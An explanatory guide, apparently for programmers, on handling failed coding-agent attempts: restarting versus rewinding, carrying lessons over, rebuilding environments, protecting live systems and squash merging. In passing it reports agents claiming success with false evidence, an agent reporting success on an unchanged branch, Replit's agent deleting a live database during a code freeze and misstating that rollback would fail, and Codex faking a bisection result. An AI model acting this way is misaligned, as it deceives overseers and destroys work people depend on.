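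The most common decisive error was acting on a false assumption, which accounted for 30.7% of failures. In one run, the agent tried to move into a project's folder, but the command failed without an error message. The agent then built an entire website in the wrong folder. The first sign of the problem came at step 23, when Git reported that there was no repository there.

In 71% of successful runs, the agent made at least one error and recovered. These recoveries took a median of 5 steps, compared with 12 for failed attempts. After the point of no return, the agent mostly tried to fix the wrong problem in 24% of failed runs and mostly repeated the same approach in another 15%. These two groups accounted for 68% of the steps wasted after that point.

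Failed repairs take more steps than successful ones partly because a successful repair ends when the problem is solved, while a failed one can continue until the agent gives up or runs out of steps. Some long repairs also succeed, so the difference in length doesn't show that the programmer should stop an agent when a repair takes more than about five steps.

The agents in these runs had no human help. A programmer who noticed that the website was in the wrong folder could have saved the work by telling the agent to move the files. Sending work back to the agent is most promising when the programmer can name the cause. A vague message such as "this still doesn't work" leaves the agent to find the cause itself, and many of these repairs failed at that step.

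A corrected attempt needs another careful review. In 26% of the failed runs, the agent claimed success and supported the claim with false evidence. In most of those cases, it began doing so at or after the point of no return.

### Good code that agents overwrite

A failed attempt may have contained better code earlier. In *Coherence Collapse*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 16,758 agent runs with human-written fixes for the same issues. They looked closely at 914 failures on SWE-bench Verified in which the agent edited the right functions but the final code was wrong.

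In 39.7% of these failures, the agent reached the right part of the code and then lost its progress. In 266 cases, it edited the right file at least three times, but none of those edits remained at the end. In another 97, it wrote something that resembled the correct fix and later overwrote or damaged it. Five of these edits matched the human fix exactly, and all five passed the benchmark's tests when the researchers restored them.

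The 39.7% figure comes from a classification that relied partly on how many words and symbols an edit shared with the human fix. Similar code can still be wrong, so the agents had not necessarily solved the task in all of those failures before breaking it. Only 30 of the 97 damaged edits matched the human fix exactly or nearly.

Testing every version of the code gives a more direct measure. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) saved the code after each step of an agent's run and later ran the benchmark's tests on every distinct version. The agents never saw the results. The study covered five models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna.

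Among runs that produced a correct version at some point, between 61% and 96% kept it correct to the end, depending on the model and benchmark. In 3% to 31%, the agent broke the code and then repaired it. The remaining 1% to 8% ended with incorrect code. Permanently losing a correct solution is therefore uncommon, even though failed runs often lose some progress.

When agents reached a correct version, they usually did so early. Their first edit to the source code was correct in 38% to 82% of these runs, and they needed 1.3 to 3.6 versions on average. These figures leave out runs that never produced correct code, so they don't show how likely a second version is to work after the first has failed.

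Agents often kept working long after producing a correct version. In the main experiments, the median successful run spent 35% to 60% of its steps after that point, mostly on tests and other checks. Some of that checking was necessary because the agent could not know that its code was correct. But a programmer who already has acceptable code should commit it before asking for improvements.

An earlier checkpoint may contain enough good work to continue from, so this is also worth checking before discarding an attempt. Attempt A had little to save because only its first commit came before the time zone error.

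### Experiments with restarting

Zhuang and colleagues, whose rewinding experiments showed that it is important to restore files and conversations together, also tested starting over. After each rejected submission, the agent got a clean copy of the files and a new conversation. It kept only a record of earlier failures, including which requirement it had missed and what the automatic checker had reported. The table shows the share of tasks completed.

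| What the agent did after a rejection | GPT-5.4, 82 long tasks | GPT-5.4 mini, same tasks | GPT-5.4, Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued from its current code | 62.2% | 33.7% | 78.7% |
| Restarted with notes on its failures | 78.0% | 43.1% | 70.8% |
| Could rewind with notes | 87.8% | 51.2% | 83.1% |

Restarting beat continuing on the long tasks for both models, which supports the slot-machine advice. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, restarting did worse, possibly because the agent restarted after every rejection, even if its work was almost finished. A programmer would usually fix a small fault in an otherwise good attempt. The experiment had no limit on time or tokens, so it shows which strategy completed more tasks, but not which used less time or fewer tokens.

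A smaller experiment started from 50 runs in which the agent had failed to meet the same requirement five times in a row. The researchers copied each failed state and told the agent to try a different approach. The agent recovered in 8% of cases when it could only continue from its current code, and in 30% when it could also rewind. This is the most direct evidence against asking an agent to correct its code again after several failed attempts.

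An attempt that looks unpromising may still be worth continuing. Srinivasan and colleagues used their recorded runs to simulate stopping an agent partway through a task and starting again with the remaining token budget. In 216 of the 224 combinations of settings they tried, letting the original run continue solved more tasks and used fewer tokens on average.

The main difficulty was predicting which runs would fail. After 20,000 tokens, the prediction models distinguished easy issues from hard ones to some extent. They did no better than chance at distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same issue, even though the agent had already run tests in 87.5% of the runs in the largest dataset.

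Restarting a run partway through can help if the moment is right. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) selected points in 30 runs where its measurements favored a fresh start over continuing. New runs with the remaining budget succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing. But always restarting at step 10 lowered the success rate, and so did restarting where GPT-6 Astra judged the run had gone wrong. Programmers don't have the paper's measurements, so it usually makes sense to let an attempt finish unless it is doing damage or clearly working on the wrong thing.

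*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson et al., 2023) found that having models repair their own code often brought only modest gains over generating new code with the same amount of computation. Better feedback, including from people, made repairs more successful. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban et al., 2025) found that models did worse when users gave their requirements over several messages instead of all at once. It suggests gathering the requirements into one message and starting a new conversation. The models in both studies are now old, but this advice is still reasonable for a session with many corrections.

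### What to carry over from a discarded attempt

A discarded attempt can still make the next one more likely to succeed. The most important thing to carry over is the reason for the rejection, written as a requirement. "The last attempt got the time zone wrong" leaves the agent to guess the right answer. A better note for attempt B would be:

> A discount code works until midnight in Chicago at the end of its last valid day. Use the date function that the sales report already uses. An earlier attempt added a second date function that wrongly used UTC, and its tests had the same error.

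The last sentence gives the reason for the other instructions and is meant to stop the agent from copying the old tests. In it, the programmer should state as fact only what they have confirmed. If they only suspect that the date function caused a failure, they should write that they suspect it, because otherwise the next attempt may start from another false assumption.

The agent's investigation of the code can also be useful. In *PAUSE*, Patel, Tan and colleagues (2026) examined 500 runs of a coding agent and found that it typically made its first edit to the source code 60% of the way through a run. Before then, it mostly read files, reproduced the bug and ran tests. An agent that starts from nothing has to repeat that work.

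Patel and colleagues tried keeping a failed run's investigation and replacing only its repair. They returned each run to a point before the first source-code edit, had a separate model call write a new plan based on what the agent had found, and let the agent continue. This solved 79 of 223 failed tasks, and the agent used 33% to 41% fewer tokens than when it restarted. An ordinary second try might also have solved some of the 79.

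Keeping the whole investigation is riskier if it contains the mistake. The agent in attempt A never found the existing date function, so its conversation would have been misleading about the shop's code. A short list of confirmed facts, such as the relevant files and the command that runs the tests, keeps most of the benefit without the old conclusions.

Old test results can be harmful too. *Looping Is Not Reliability* (2026) tested the effect of giving models information from an earlier version of the code. In 135 trials that started with correct code, a model with 14 billion parameters broke the code 4 times when given current test evidence and 34 times when given outdated evidence. The model was small, and it also broke correct code fairly often in a control condition, so outdated evidence may not explain the whole difference. Still, there is little reason to take the risk when the agent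 can rerun the tests.

The programmer might sort the contents of attempt A like this:

| Part of attempt A | What to do with it |
|---|---|
| Script that adds the database column | Reuse it after checking it again |
| New date function | Leave it out and name the existing function |
| Checkout rule | Have the agent write it again, because it relies on the new function |
| Tests | Keep the useful cases, but replace the expected times |
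| Agent's summary and test output | Leave them out |
| Reason for rejection | Put it in the new task description |

To reuse the script, the programmer could apply attempt A's first commit to the new branch with `git cherry-pick`. Letting the agent write everything again is simpler for a change this small, but reusing a finished part of a large change can save a lot of time if the programmer knows that part does not depend on the faulty code. It is safest to keep the old branch until the new attempt passes review.

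Lessons that apply beyond the current task can go in a file that the agent reads in every session. Anthropic's reinforcement learning engineering team adds instructions to its file when Claude Code keeps making the same mistake with its tools. The shop could record there that its business day follows Chicago time and which function calculates when a day ends. An agent that later schedules weekend sales would then start with the information that attempt A lacked.

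## Rebuilding the environment for a new attempt

Discarding attempt A removes its code, but the database column stays on the programmer's computer, along with any packages the agent installed. Attempt B then starts from the same commit as attempt A but in a different environment, so its tests can pass or fail for reasons unrelated to its code. To avoid this, the programmer can rebuild the environment from written instructions or restore a machine snapshot taken before attempt A.

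### How leftovers affect the next attempt

A false failure is the easier problem to notice. The database rejects attempt B's script because the column already exists. A programmer who remembers attempt A will know why, but the agent has no record of it and may delete the step that adds the column. The tests then pass on this computer, but the checkout program fails on every database without the column, including the live one.

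A false pass is harder to spot. Suppose attempt A installed a date library, and attempt B's code uses it without adding it to the project's list of required packages. The tests pass because the library is still installed. The CI service would catch the omission on its clean machine, but only after the agent had finished.

A fresh environment can also lack work that the agent's to-do list marks as done. The blog post *My AI Agent Said It Was Done. It Hadn't Done Anything* describes an agent that was told to commit only after the tests passed, and ran out of turns before committing any code. The resumed run started in a fresh worktree with the old to-do list, on which most steps were ticked off. It put off one remaining step, ticked the other and reported success on a branch with no changes. The programmer now has the system commit unfinished work whenever a run fails, and tells a resumed agent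 to compare the branch with the list before it continues.

### Worktrees, containers and virtual machines

A programmer can give attempt B its own worktree, container or virtual machine. These options differ in how much of attempt A's environment they keep out of attempt B.

| | Worktree | Container | Virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working files | Separate | Separate, unless it uses the programmer's folder | Separate, unless it uses the programmer's folder |
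| Packages inside the project folder | Separate | Separate, unless it uses the programmer's folder | Separate, unless it uses the programmer's folder |
| Packages installed for the whole computer | Shared | Separate | Separate |
| Database | Shared | Separate if it runs and stores its data inside | Separate if it runs and stores its data inside |
| Operating system kernel | Shared | Shared | Separate |
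| Outside services | Shared | Shared, unless the network blocks them | Shared, unless the network blocks them |

A worktree is the quickest to create and isolates the least. According to Git's manual, it shares everything in the repository except a few files, such as the record of which commit the folder is on. Attempt A's column will still be there when attempt B runs in its own worktree, because both folders use the same local database.

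A new worktree also lacks installed packages and files that Git ignores, such as `.env`, where many projects keep settings and passwords. Claude Code can copy ignored files into each new worktree if the user lists them. If the shop's `.env` file contains the address of the local database, copying it connects attempt B to the database that attempt A changed. If the programmer told Claude Code during attempt A to stop asking about a particular shell command, that approval normally also applies in the repository's other worktrees and remains after attempt A's worktree is deleted.

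A container has its own files and packages but uses the host computer's kernel, the core of the operating system. Docker's *Use containers to Build, Share and Run your applications* says container images are typically tens of megabytes, compared with tens of gigabytes for a virtual machine, which includes a full operating system. Deleting a container removes the packages inside it, but it removes the database column only if the database kept its data in the container. Many projects store the data in a separate volume so that it survives, and then the column survives too.

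Virtual machines give stronger isolation than containers. Cognition, which makes the agent Devin, chose them because it runs untrusted code and because many projects need to start their own containers, which is difficult from inside a container. Snapshots were slow on the rented machines it had been using, so it built its own software for running virtual machines.

An agent running in a virtual machine may still have access to the programmer's files. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes a product that runs each agent in a small virtual machine with its own kernel and network. By default, its run command gives the agent write access to the current folder, so every edit appears on the programmer's computer immediately. The agent can also edit Git hooks, which are scripts that Git runs on actions such as committing, and `git diff` does not show those changes. In clone mode, the agent edits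 a private copy of the repository but can still read everything in the original folder, including `.env`.

An isolated environment can also contain leftovers from an earlier attempt. According to Docker, packages and databases inside one of these sandboxes remain until someone deletes the sandbox, so running attempt B in attempt A's sandbox would bring back the original problem.

### Rebuilding from written instructions

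In a rebuild, the programmer deletes the old environment and has a script create a new one. For the discount codes, the steps might be:

1. **Start from a fixed base image.** An image is a saved set of files from which a container or virtual machine starts. The instructions should name an exact version, because an image labelled "latest" may be different next month. Programmers often write this step and the next in a Dockerfile, a text file of commands for building an image.
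2. **Install exact package versions.** A lock file in the repository records the version of every package the project uses. The date library from attempt A is not in the main branch's lock file, so the rebuild leaves it out.
3. **Create the database.** The script checks out the starting commit, creates an empty database and runs the project's migrations, the scripts that change the database's structure, in order. Attempt A's migration never reached the main branch, so the new database has no expiry column.
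4. **Load test data.** A small invented set of customers and discount codes is enough. It should include some codes without expiry dates, since the shop has already issued codes like that.
5. **Run the existing tests before the agent starts.** This is the baseline. If two tests fail now, the agent did not break them, and the programmer should either fix the cause or tell the agent about it.

The baseline is especially useful for the discount codes. The programmer's computer runs on Chicago time, while many container images use UTC. A test that depends on the system time zone could pass on one and fail on the other before the agent changes any code. Without a baseline, the programmer might think attempt B had introduced the same kind of error that ruined attempt A.

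Coding services that run agents on their own servers automate parts of the rebuild. Cursor's *Cloud Environment Setup* lets a team supply a Dockerfile and an install script, or have an agent work out the setup and save it. An agent-written setup deserves the same review as other code, because every later attempt depends on it.

### Restoring a machine snapshot

Restoring a saved machine is usually much quicker than rebuilding one. If a rebuild takes 12 minutes and a restore takes one, rebuilding for each of five attempts takes an hour, while rebuilding once and restoring a snapshot for each attempt takes 17 minutes.

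Many cloud services start new sessions from a saved copy of an environment that has already been set up. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* says that each session gets a fresh virtual machine, but the setup script normally runs only for the first one. The service saves the disk afterward and starts later sessions from that copy for about seven days. OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, as of April 2026, describes a similar copy that Codex keeps for up to 12 hours. When Codex starts a new task from the copy, it switches to the task's branch and can run a second script to update packages.

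The Anthropic and Cursor copies hold only what is on disk. A database server that was running when the service saved the disk has to be restarted, but its data may still be there.

A snapshot also brings back changes that nobody wrote down. If it was taken after attempt A ran its migration, it contains the column, even though nothing in the repository records it. Changing the setup instructions may not fix this. According to a reply in the Cursor forum thread *How to make cloud to pick up my Dockerfile?*, an earlier saved snapshot overrides the Dockerfile until the user deletes the saved environment. A reply in another thread, *Terrible cloud agent experience*, acknowledges that changing the setup files does not always replace the old snapshot. A programmer could correct a package version, start attempt B and still get the wrong version.

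Passwords can return in the same way. Cursor notes that a snapshot may save `.env.local` files and make them available to later agents.

The safest time to take the snapshot is right after the baseline tests pass and before any agent starts work. The programmer should rebuild it whenever the lock file, the migrations or the setup script changes. DAPLab's *StateFork* (2026) describes a tool for comparing the options. The tool saves and restores several kinds of container and virtual machine with the same commands, and measures the time and storage each needs.

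### Continuing from a failed attempt's machine

In the main experiment of *Returning to Development States* (Graviet and Shah, 2026), continuing from snapshots taken in the middle of failed attempts solved far fewer tasks than starting over with the same number of tokens. Graviet and Shah had expected it to solve more. The potential benefit of such a snapshot is that the agent may already have installed the right packages, reproduced a bug and set up a database, all of which a fresh attempt has to repeat.

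The experiment ran Claude Haiku 4.5 five times with each method on each of five tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, with a limit of one million tokens per run. With fresh retries, the agent could make three attempts from the original state within that limit. With snapshots, the whole machine was saved at promising points during a first attempt, and up to two new agents then continued from saved states. A program ranked those states by simple signs of progress, such as file edits and test runs.

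| Task | Solved with fresh retries | Solved with snapshots |
|---|---|---|
| git-multibranch | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| extract-elf | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| custom-memory-heap-crash | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| code-from-image | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| large-scale-text-editing | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Total | 17 of 25 | 6 of 25 |

Graviet and Shah give four explanations. The first attempt and its successors shared one budget, so each could run short. A snapshot preserved mistakes, and an agent that started from a plausible but wrong solution tended to keep editing around it. The new agent inherited the machine without the old agent's understanding of it, and in one case the new agent used about 190,000 tokens, while a successful fresh attempt needed about 90,000. Finally, the ranking was poor. Early versions sometimes counted installing a package, or an agent's claim to have finished, as strong evidence of progress.

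Zhuang and colleagues' agents did better by rewinding than by restarting. They had the matching conversation, a note about the failure and no token limit. Graviet and Shah's new agents had a token limit and had neither the matching conversation nor a note about the failure.

Continuing from a snapshot sometimes rescued a failed attempt. In a follow-up on extract-elf, it recovered 67% of failed first attempts, compared with an overall success rate of 38% for independent retries on that task. On another task, regex-log, continuing from a snapshot recovered only 13%. Extract-elf did not need a full snapshot, since agents that started from a saved Git diff, or from a replay of the earlier commands, succeeded in all four runs.

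The result reversed when the progress was in a database. Graviet and Shah built a task whose final check required a database stored outside the repository. They saved the machine's state partway through and gave new agents 200,000 tokens to finish.

| Starting point | Solved |
|---|---|
| Original state | 0 of 5 |
| Original state with the saved Git diff | 0 of 5 |
| Full machine snapshot | 4 of 5 |

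The successful agents used only 21,000 to 41,000 tokens. In the one failure, the database existed, but the agent read the last migration without applying it, started the server and declared the task complete.

This task was designed so that a Git diff could not capture the progress, so it provides little evidence of how often real tasks are like that. It also leaves out a third option, which is to keep a diff and a committed script that recreates the database. That would preserve the useful work in a form a programmer can read, and Attempt A's first commit contains such a script.

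The main comparison also has limits. If the two methods were equally good, one or the other would win all five tasks about one time in 16, ignoring ties. The five tasks were not a random sample, Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and Terminal-Bench consists mostly of work on files, which favours retries. Graviet works at Daytona, whose snapshots the experiment used. This is a reason for some caution about the database task, but little reason to doubt the main result, which went against the company's product.

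### Rolling back one stage of the setup

Sometimes the setup itself goes wrong. *HerAgent* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from DataHub, a project with a web interface. An agent successfully installed version 17 of Node, a program that runs JavaScript. Seven steps later, the web interface failed to start because that version had dropped an old function the project needed. Undoing only the last command would have left the wrong version in place, and starting again would have thrown away several correct steps.

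HerAgent divides the setup into blocks, each of which does one job, such as installing system packages or preparing the test tools. It works as follows:

1. The agent reads the repository without changing it, then writes a script and a check for each block.
2. It runs the blocks in order in a container and saves an image of the container after each block that passes its check.
3. If a block fails, the agent tries a fix in the running container. It writes a successful fix into the block's script, restores the previous image and runs the corrected block from there.
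4. If the cause seems to lie in an earlier block, the agent restores the image from before that block, repairs it and runs the later blocks again.
5. When every block has passed, the program runs all the scripts in a clean container and accepts the setup only if they work there too.

In the DataHub example, the agent would return to the image from before the block that installed Node and keep the system packages installed earlier.

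Li and colleagues compared HerAgent with the published results of earlier setup agents that used the same language models.

| Benchmark | Earlier agent | HerAgent, same model | HerAgent, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExecutionAgent-Bench | 66.0% | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| Repo2Run-Bench | 86.0% | 87.1% | 94.0% |
| SetupBench | 46.3% | 70.4% | 90.7% |
| Installamatic-Bench | 52.0% | 85.0% | 92.5% |

HerAgent's figures count a project as a success if any of three runs worked, but not all the earlier agents had three tries. On SetupBench, HerAgent's three rounds with GPT-4.1 succeeded 48.1%, 63.0% and 64.8% of the time. If the earlier agent's 46.3% came from single runs, it should be compared with the average of those rounds, which makes the gap about 12 percentage points instead of 24. The gain on Repo2Run-Bench is small whichever way runs are counted.

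In a test on SetupBench that switched off parts of the system, final success fell from 90.7% to 25.9% when the agent repaired the running container but did not write its fixes into the scripts. Many of those setups had worked until the program tried to recreate them. The same thing happens when someone gets a project running by typing a few commands and never adds them to the setup script.

Saving the fixes mattered more than using blocks. A version that worked one command at a time but still saved its fixes reached 77.8%, and took about 5 minutes per task instead of 21. Rollback to an earlier block happened only 20 times across the four benchmarks, and 14 of those cases ended in success. The benchmarks may not represent projects that are harder to rebuild because they need private credentials, paid services or several connected machines.

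### Effects that no rebuild can undo

A rebuild restores only what is inside the environment. If attempt A had emailed test discount codes to real customers, deleting its container would not remove the emails from their inboxes. A team can withdraw a package that an agent published by mistake, but other people may already have downloaded it. Repeating an attempt can also send the same email twice.

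Payments carry the same risk, as in the earlier example of the school laptop. The program normally saves a record of each charge to avoid charging twice, but restoring a snapshot from before the charge can lose that record. Without the record, the program may charge the customer again unless the payment service recognises the repeated request, according to the conference organiser AI Engineer.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out Replit's coding agent when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025). Lemkin had declared a code freeze, so the agent was not supposed to change anything.

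The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he tried one and recovered the data. The agent later wrote that it had "panicked" when database queries came back empty. The model generated this explanation after the event, so it is weak evidence of what caused the deletion.

The people involved could fix one cause, the agent's access to the live database. SaaStr's *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding* reports that the preview and live versions of the application shared a single database, which Lemkin's team had not realised, and that the agent kept changing code despite eleven warnings in capital letters. An agent may fail to follow a warning in a prompt, but it cannot delete the contents of the live database by mistake if it does not have the password.

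Fortune reports that Replit responded by automatically separating development and production databases, improving rollback and starting work on a planning-only mode. According to Replit's *Development and production*, a published application now uses the production database, while the editor continues to use the development one.

Tang and colleagues found that hard-to-reverse damage was very rare in the real sessions they studied. But the loss from a single case can far exceed the time saved in many successful sessions, so prevention is still worthwhile.

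### Keeping agents away from live systems

The first precaution is to give the agent no production credentials. OpenAI's cloud service makes secrets available to the setup script, removes them before the agent starts, and turns off the agent's internet access by default. Docker's sandboxes keep the keys for AI services outside the virtual machine and add them to requests as they leave. The agent can't copy the keys, but it can still use the access they give. The sandboxes also forward requests to the programmer's SSH keys by default, so a program inside can log in to any server that accepts those keys.

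Before starting an attempt on a personal computer, the programmer should check which credentials the agent could find. These include saved logins for cloud services, database passwords in the shell's settings and secrets in `.env` files. Hiding the live database's password in one file doesn't help if the agent can read it in another.

Using separate databases protects live data while the agent works, but not after the merge. Attempt B's migration only adds a column. A migration that removed one would delete data from the live database as soon as the shop released it, even though the agent never had access to that database. The programmer should read migrations especially carefully, and test any that delete or rewrite data on a copy of the live database with customers' personal details removed.

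The shop also needs to store backups under an account whose credentials the agent never has, so that the agent cannot delete them. Someone should regularly restore one into an empty database and check that recent orders are there. Restoring a nightly backup can still lose up to a day's orders, so the shop should take another backup immediately before releasing a risky migration.

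## Squash merging: one commit for the accepted change

Attempt B has passed review, and the programmer has to decide how to merge its five checkpoint commits. A squash merge adds their combined result to the main branch as a single new commit, leaving the checkpoints out of the branch's history. This suits most agent work, since checkpoints often contain unfinished code. But squashing also drops information that the team may want later, unless someone keeps it elsewhere.

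### What Git does in a squash merge

On GitHub, the programmer selects the squash option when merging the pull request. The equivalent commands are:

```
git switch main
git pull
git merge --squash attempt-b
git commit -m "Let discount codes expire"
```

The third command applies the branch's combined changes to the programmer's files without committing them, and the fourth makes the commit. Suppose a colleague merged another change, N, while the agent was working. The history then changes like this:

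```
Before:   L---M---N                    main
               \
                B1--B2--B3--B4--B5     attempt-b

After:    L---M---N---S                main
               \
                B1--B2--B3--B4--B5     attempt-b
```

The new commit, S, has one parent, N. Its files are the same as an ordinary merge would have produced, but S has no link to B1 through B5. Git checks whether a branch is merged by following the links from each commit to its parents, so it doesn't count attempt B as merged. `git branch --merged` doesn't list it, and `git branch -d` may refuse to delete it. The programmer can force the deletion with `-D`, but should first check that S is on the main branch, because `-D` also deletes unmerged work.

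### Other ways to merge

| Method | What the main branch gets | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Squash merge | One new commit | Revert one commit |
| Ordinary merge | B1 to B5, plus a merge commit with two parents, N and B5 | Revert the merge commit |
| Rebase | Copies of B1 to B5 placed after N, with new identifiers | Revert all five copies |
| Hand-arranged series | As many commits as the programmer chooses | Revert one or more of them |

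A squash keeps false starts out of the shared history. If the agent added a library in B2 and removed it in B4, the diff of S contains neither change. The diff also omits a password that the agent committed and then deleted, but the shop must still change the password because the old commits remain on the branch and in the pull request.

The programmer also gets to write one message for the whole change. "Discount codes stop working at midnight in Chicago at the end of their last valid day" is more useful a year later than five messages such as "fix failing test".

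An ordinary merge can look almost as tidy in the log. The command `git log --first-parent` follows only the first parent of each merge, so it shows one entry per merged branch and hides the checkpoints. But anyone who forgets the option sees every checkpoint from every agent.

To merge a hand-arranged series of commits, the programmer first reorders, combines and rewords them with `git rebase -i`. Attempt B might become two commits, one for the database script and one for everything else. This takes time, and the programmer has to test each new commit because that combination of changes may never have been run.

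### Reverting the change

If the expiry rule causes trouble, `git revert` followed by the identifier of S makes a new commit that undoes S. Later changes to the same lines can cause conflicts, but there is only one commit to revert.

Reverting an ordinary merge also takes one command, but the branch still counts as merged in Git. If the programmer later fixes the branch and merges it again, the original changes do not come back unless the programmer first reverts the revert.

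Reverting S does not reverse the database migration. The live database keeps the new column and the dates staff have entered, but the old checkout program ignores them, so expired codes start working again. Removing the column would take another migration, which would delete the dates.

The revert also removes the migration script from the repository, so a database built from scratch afterwards will lack the column, while the live one still has it. Keeping the script and undoing only the code that uses the column is usually safer, but a squash makes this harder because the script and the code are in the same commit. The shop could have avoided the problem by merging the migration first, in its own pull request, and then the checkout rule.

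### Finding the commit that caused a fault

Bisection is a search for the commit that introduced a fault. The programmer gives `git bisect` a commit that works and a later one that doesn't. Git checks out a commit halfway between them, the programmer or a script tests it, and the result rules out half of the candidates. Finding one bad commit among *n* takes at most

⌈log₂ *n*⌉

tests, where the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose the shop merges 64 agent-written changes, each with five checkpoints. With squash merges there are 64 candidates and the search takes 6 tests. With all the checkpoints there are 320, and it takes 9.

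The three extra tests leave a much smaller diff to read. If a typical change is 300 lines, the longer search might narrow the bug to about 60 of them. This is the main technical argument against squashing. Inferal, a company that writes about version control for agents, considers going further and making every file write a commit, so that a search could identify the exact file change that introduced a bug. At 300 writes per task, the 64 changes would produce 19,200 commits, but a search would still take only 15 tests. Inferal concedes that committing every write would add noise.

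But checkpoints often don't build. If the agent saved B2 halfway through renaming a function, nobody can test it. The programmer can tell Git to skip it, but if B1 works and B3 has the fault, Git can only narrow the cause to B2 or B3. It's worse if a checkpoint runs but fails for an unrelated reason, because a script may mark it as bad and make Git search the wrong half of the commits.

Ordinary merges allow a compromise, which is to search in two stages. With the `--first-parent` option, Git searches only the 64 merge commits, which takes 6 tests. The programmer can then search the five checkpoints in up to 3 more tests, if the checkpoints build. A team that squashes can do something similar by fetching the old commits from the pull request on GitHub. That second search will miss any fault that arises only in combination with N, because attempt B's branch started before N existed.

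An agent can search for the commit that caused a bug, but someone should check its answer. In *Agentic coding notes from Galapogos Island*, the programmer Luu describes asking Codex to do this for a user interface that had no tests. After several obviously wrong answers, Codex named a plausible commit and produced a video of the feature working before that commit and failing after it. Luu tried both versions by hand and found that the agent had built an artificial browser environment to fake the failure. The model was an early version of GPT-5, but checking any model's answer takes little work, since it only requires running the suspected commit and the one before it in the real environment.

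### Branches that build on a squashed one

Squashing causes the most trouble when another branch started from the squashed one. Suppose an agent started a branch from B5 for work on weekend sales before attempt B was merged, and added commits C1 and C2. After the squash, the new branch's history still contains commits B1 to B5, which are not in the main branch's history.

Perforce, which sells a rival version-control system called P4, explains why this happens. Before merging, Git looks for the nearest commit that both branches descend from. A squash discards the links that would have led Git to attempt B's work, so here it goes back to M. A pull request for weekend sales would therefore show attempt B's changes again. If C1 edited the expiry rule, Git would also report a conflict, because the rule appears to have been written independently on each branch since M. P4's server records each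 file merge, and users cannot rewrite those records.

The remedy in Git is to move only the new commits:

```
git rebase --onto main attempt-b weekend-sales
```

This copies C1 and C2 to the end of the main branch and leaves B1 to B5 behind. It works only if the programmer still has the `attempt-b` branch or knows the identifier of B5, which is a reason not to delete a branch while others depend on it. An ordinary merge would have avoided the problem.

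### When one commit is too few

A squash commit is easy to review, revert and search only if the change is fairly small. If an agent replaces the shop's payment system overnight and the programmer squashes 4,000 lines into one commit, a bisection that ends at that commit still leaves 4,000 lines to search. Reverting the commit would also remove the parts that worked.

Large changes are better split into several commits that each build and pass the tests. Meta (2022), introducing its version-control system Sapling, describes splitting a feature into a stack of small commits and reviewing each one separately. On GitHub, a team can get much the same result by giving the agent a series of smaller tasks and squashing each pull request. The agent's own checkpoints are a poor guide to where to split, because the agent may save partway through one idea or after finishing several.

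### Keeping the reasoning and the authorship

`git blame` shows which commit last changed each line of a file, with its author and date. After the squash, it shows squash commit S for every line that came from attempt B. If the programmer had corrected two lines by hand on the branch, nothing in S would distinguish them from the agent's lines.

| Information | Does the squash commit keep it? | Where else to find it |
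|---|---|---|
| Final code | Yes | – |
| Purpose of the change | Only if someone writes it in the message | Pull request |
| Checkpoints and their diffs | No | Pull request on GitHub |
| Lines the programmer edited | No | Pull request, if they were separate commits |
| Name of the agent | Only if the message includes it | Pull request or session record |
| Prompts and replies | No | Session record |

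The usual way to name the agent is a trailer, a labelled line at the end of a commit message, such as `Co-authored-by:` followed by a name and an email address. A trailer shows that an agent took part, but not which lines it wrote. Squashing can also lose the trailer, because `git merge --squash` drafts a message that indents the old messages, and Git doesn't recognise indented lines as trailers. If the programmer supplies a new message with `-m`, as in the commands above, it replaces the draft entirely. The programmer therefore has to copy any trailers that matter into the final message.

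For many teams, the pull request is a good enough record. But it is stored on GitHub, so an ordinary copy of the repository doesn't include it, and a team that moves to another service may leave it behind. If the commit message includes the pull request's number, people at least know where to look.

A session record also contains the instructions that led to the code. Entire, the tool behind the SWE-chat dataset, stores these records on a separate branch of the same repository, so squashing attempt B doesn't affect them. The link can again be lost, however, because Entire connects each record to a commit through a trailer. If S doesn't include the trailer, the record still exists, but nobody who starts from S will find it.

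*Software Is Made Between Commits*, by the code-editor company Zed, argues for replacing this arrangement. It argues that the conversation that generates code is becoming the true source of the software, and that Git was never designed to keep the conversation and the code connected as both change. Zed is building a version-control system, DeltaDB, to do this. A reader can learn things from the conversation that a diff doesn't show, such as whether the programmer asked for midnight or the agent chose it. But the conversation may also contain passwords or customers' details, which a team would have to remove before sharing it. And few people will read a two-hour session to learn one fact that could have been in the commit message.

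### Merge queues

Attempt B could pass every check on its branch and still break the main branch. If N renamed the date function that attempt B calls, Git would report no conflict because the two changes touch different lines, but the merged program would fail.

A merge queue prevents this. It tests each pull request against the main branch with everything ahead of that request in the queue already applied (Pan, 2026). A request merges only if those tests pass, so the main branch stays "green", meaning that its tests pass.

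The simplest queue handles one pull request at a time. With a half-hour build, it can merge at most 48 a day, which is ample for a small shop but not for a large group of agents. On a podcast, Mitchell Hashimoto, a founder of the software company HashiCorp, said queues would become "completely untenable" with ten to a thousand times as many changes. Danjou, in *Merge Queues Were Built for Humans. Agents Don't Wait*, quotes this and agrees about the simple kind. Danjou runs Mergify, which sells merge queues, and says so. The article lists three ways to go faster:

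- **Speculation:** test the first request, the first two together and the first three together at the same time, on the assumption that all will pass.
- **Batching:** test a group of requests together and merge them all if they pass.
- **Bisection on failure:** split a failed batch to find the culprit and let the rest through. Trunk's *Merge Queue* (2026) describes a setting that runs these extra tests separately, so that they don't delay other requests.

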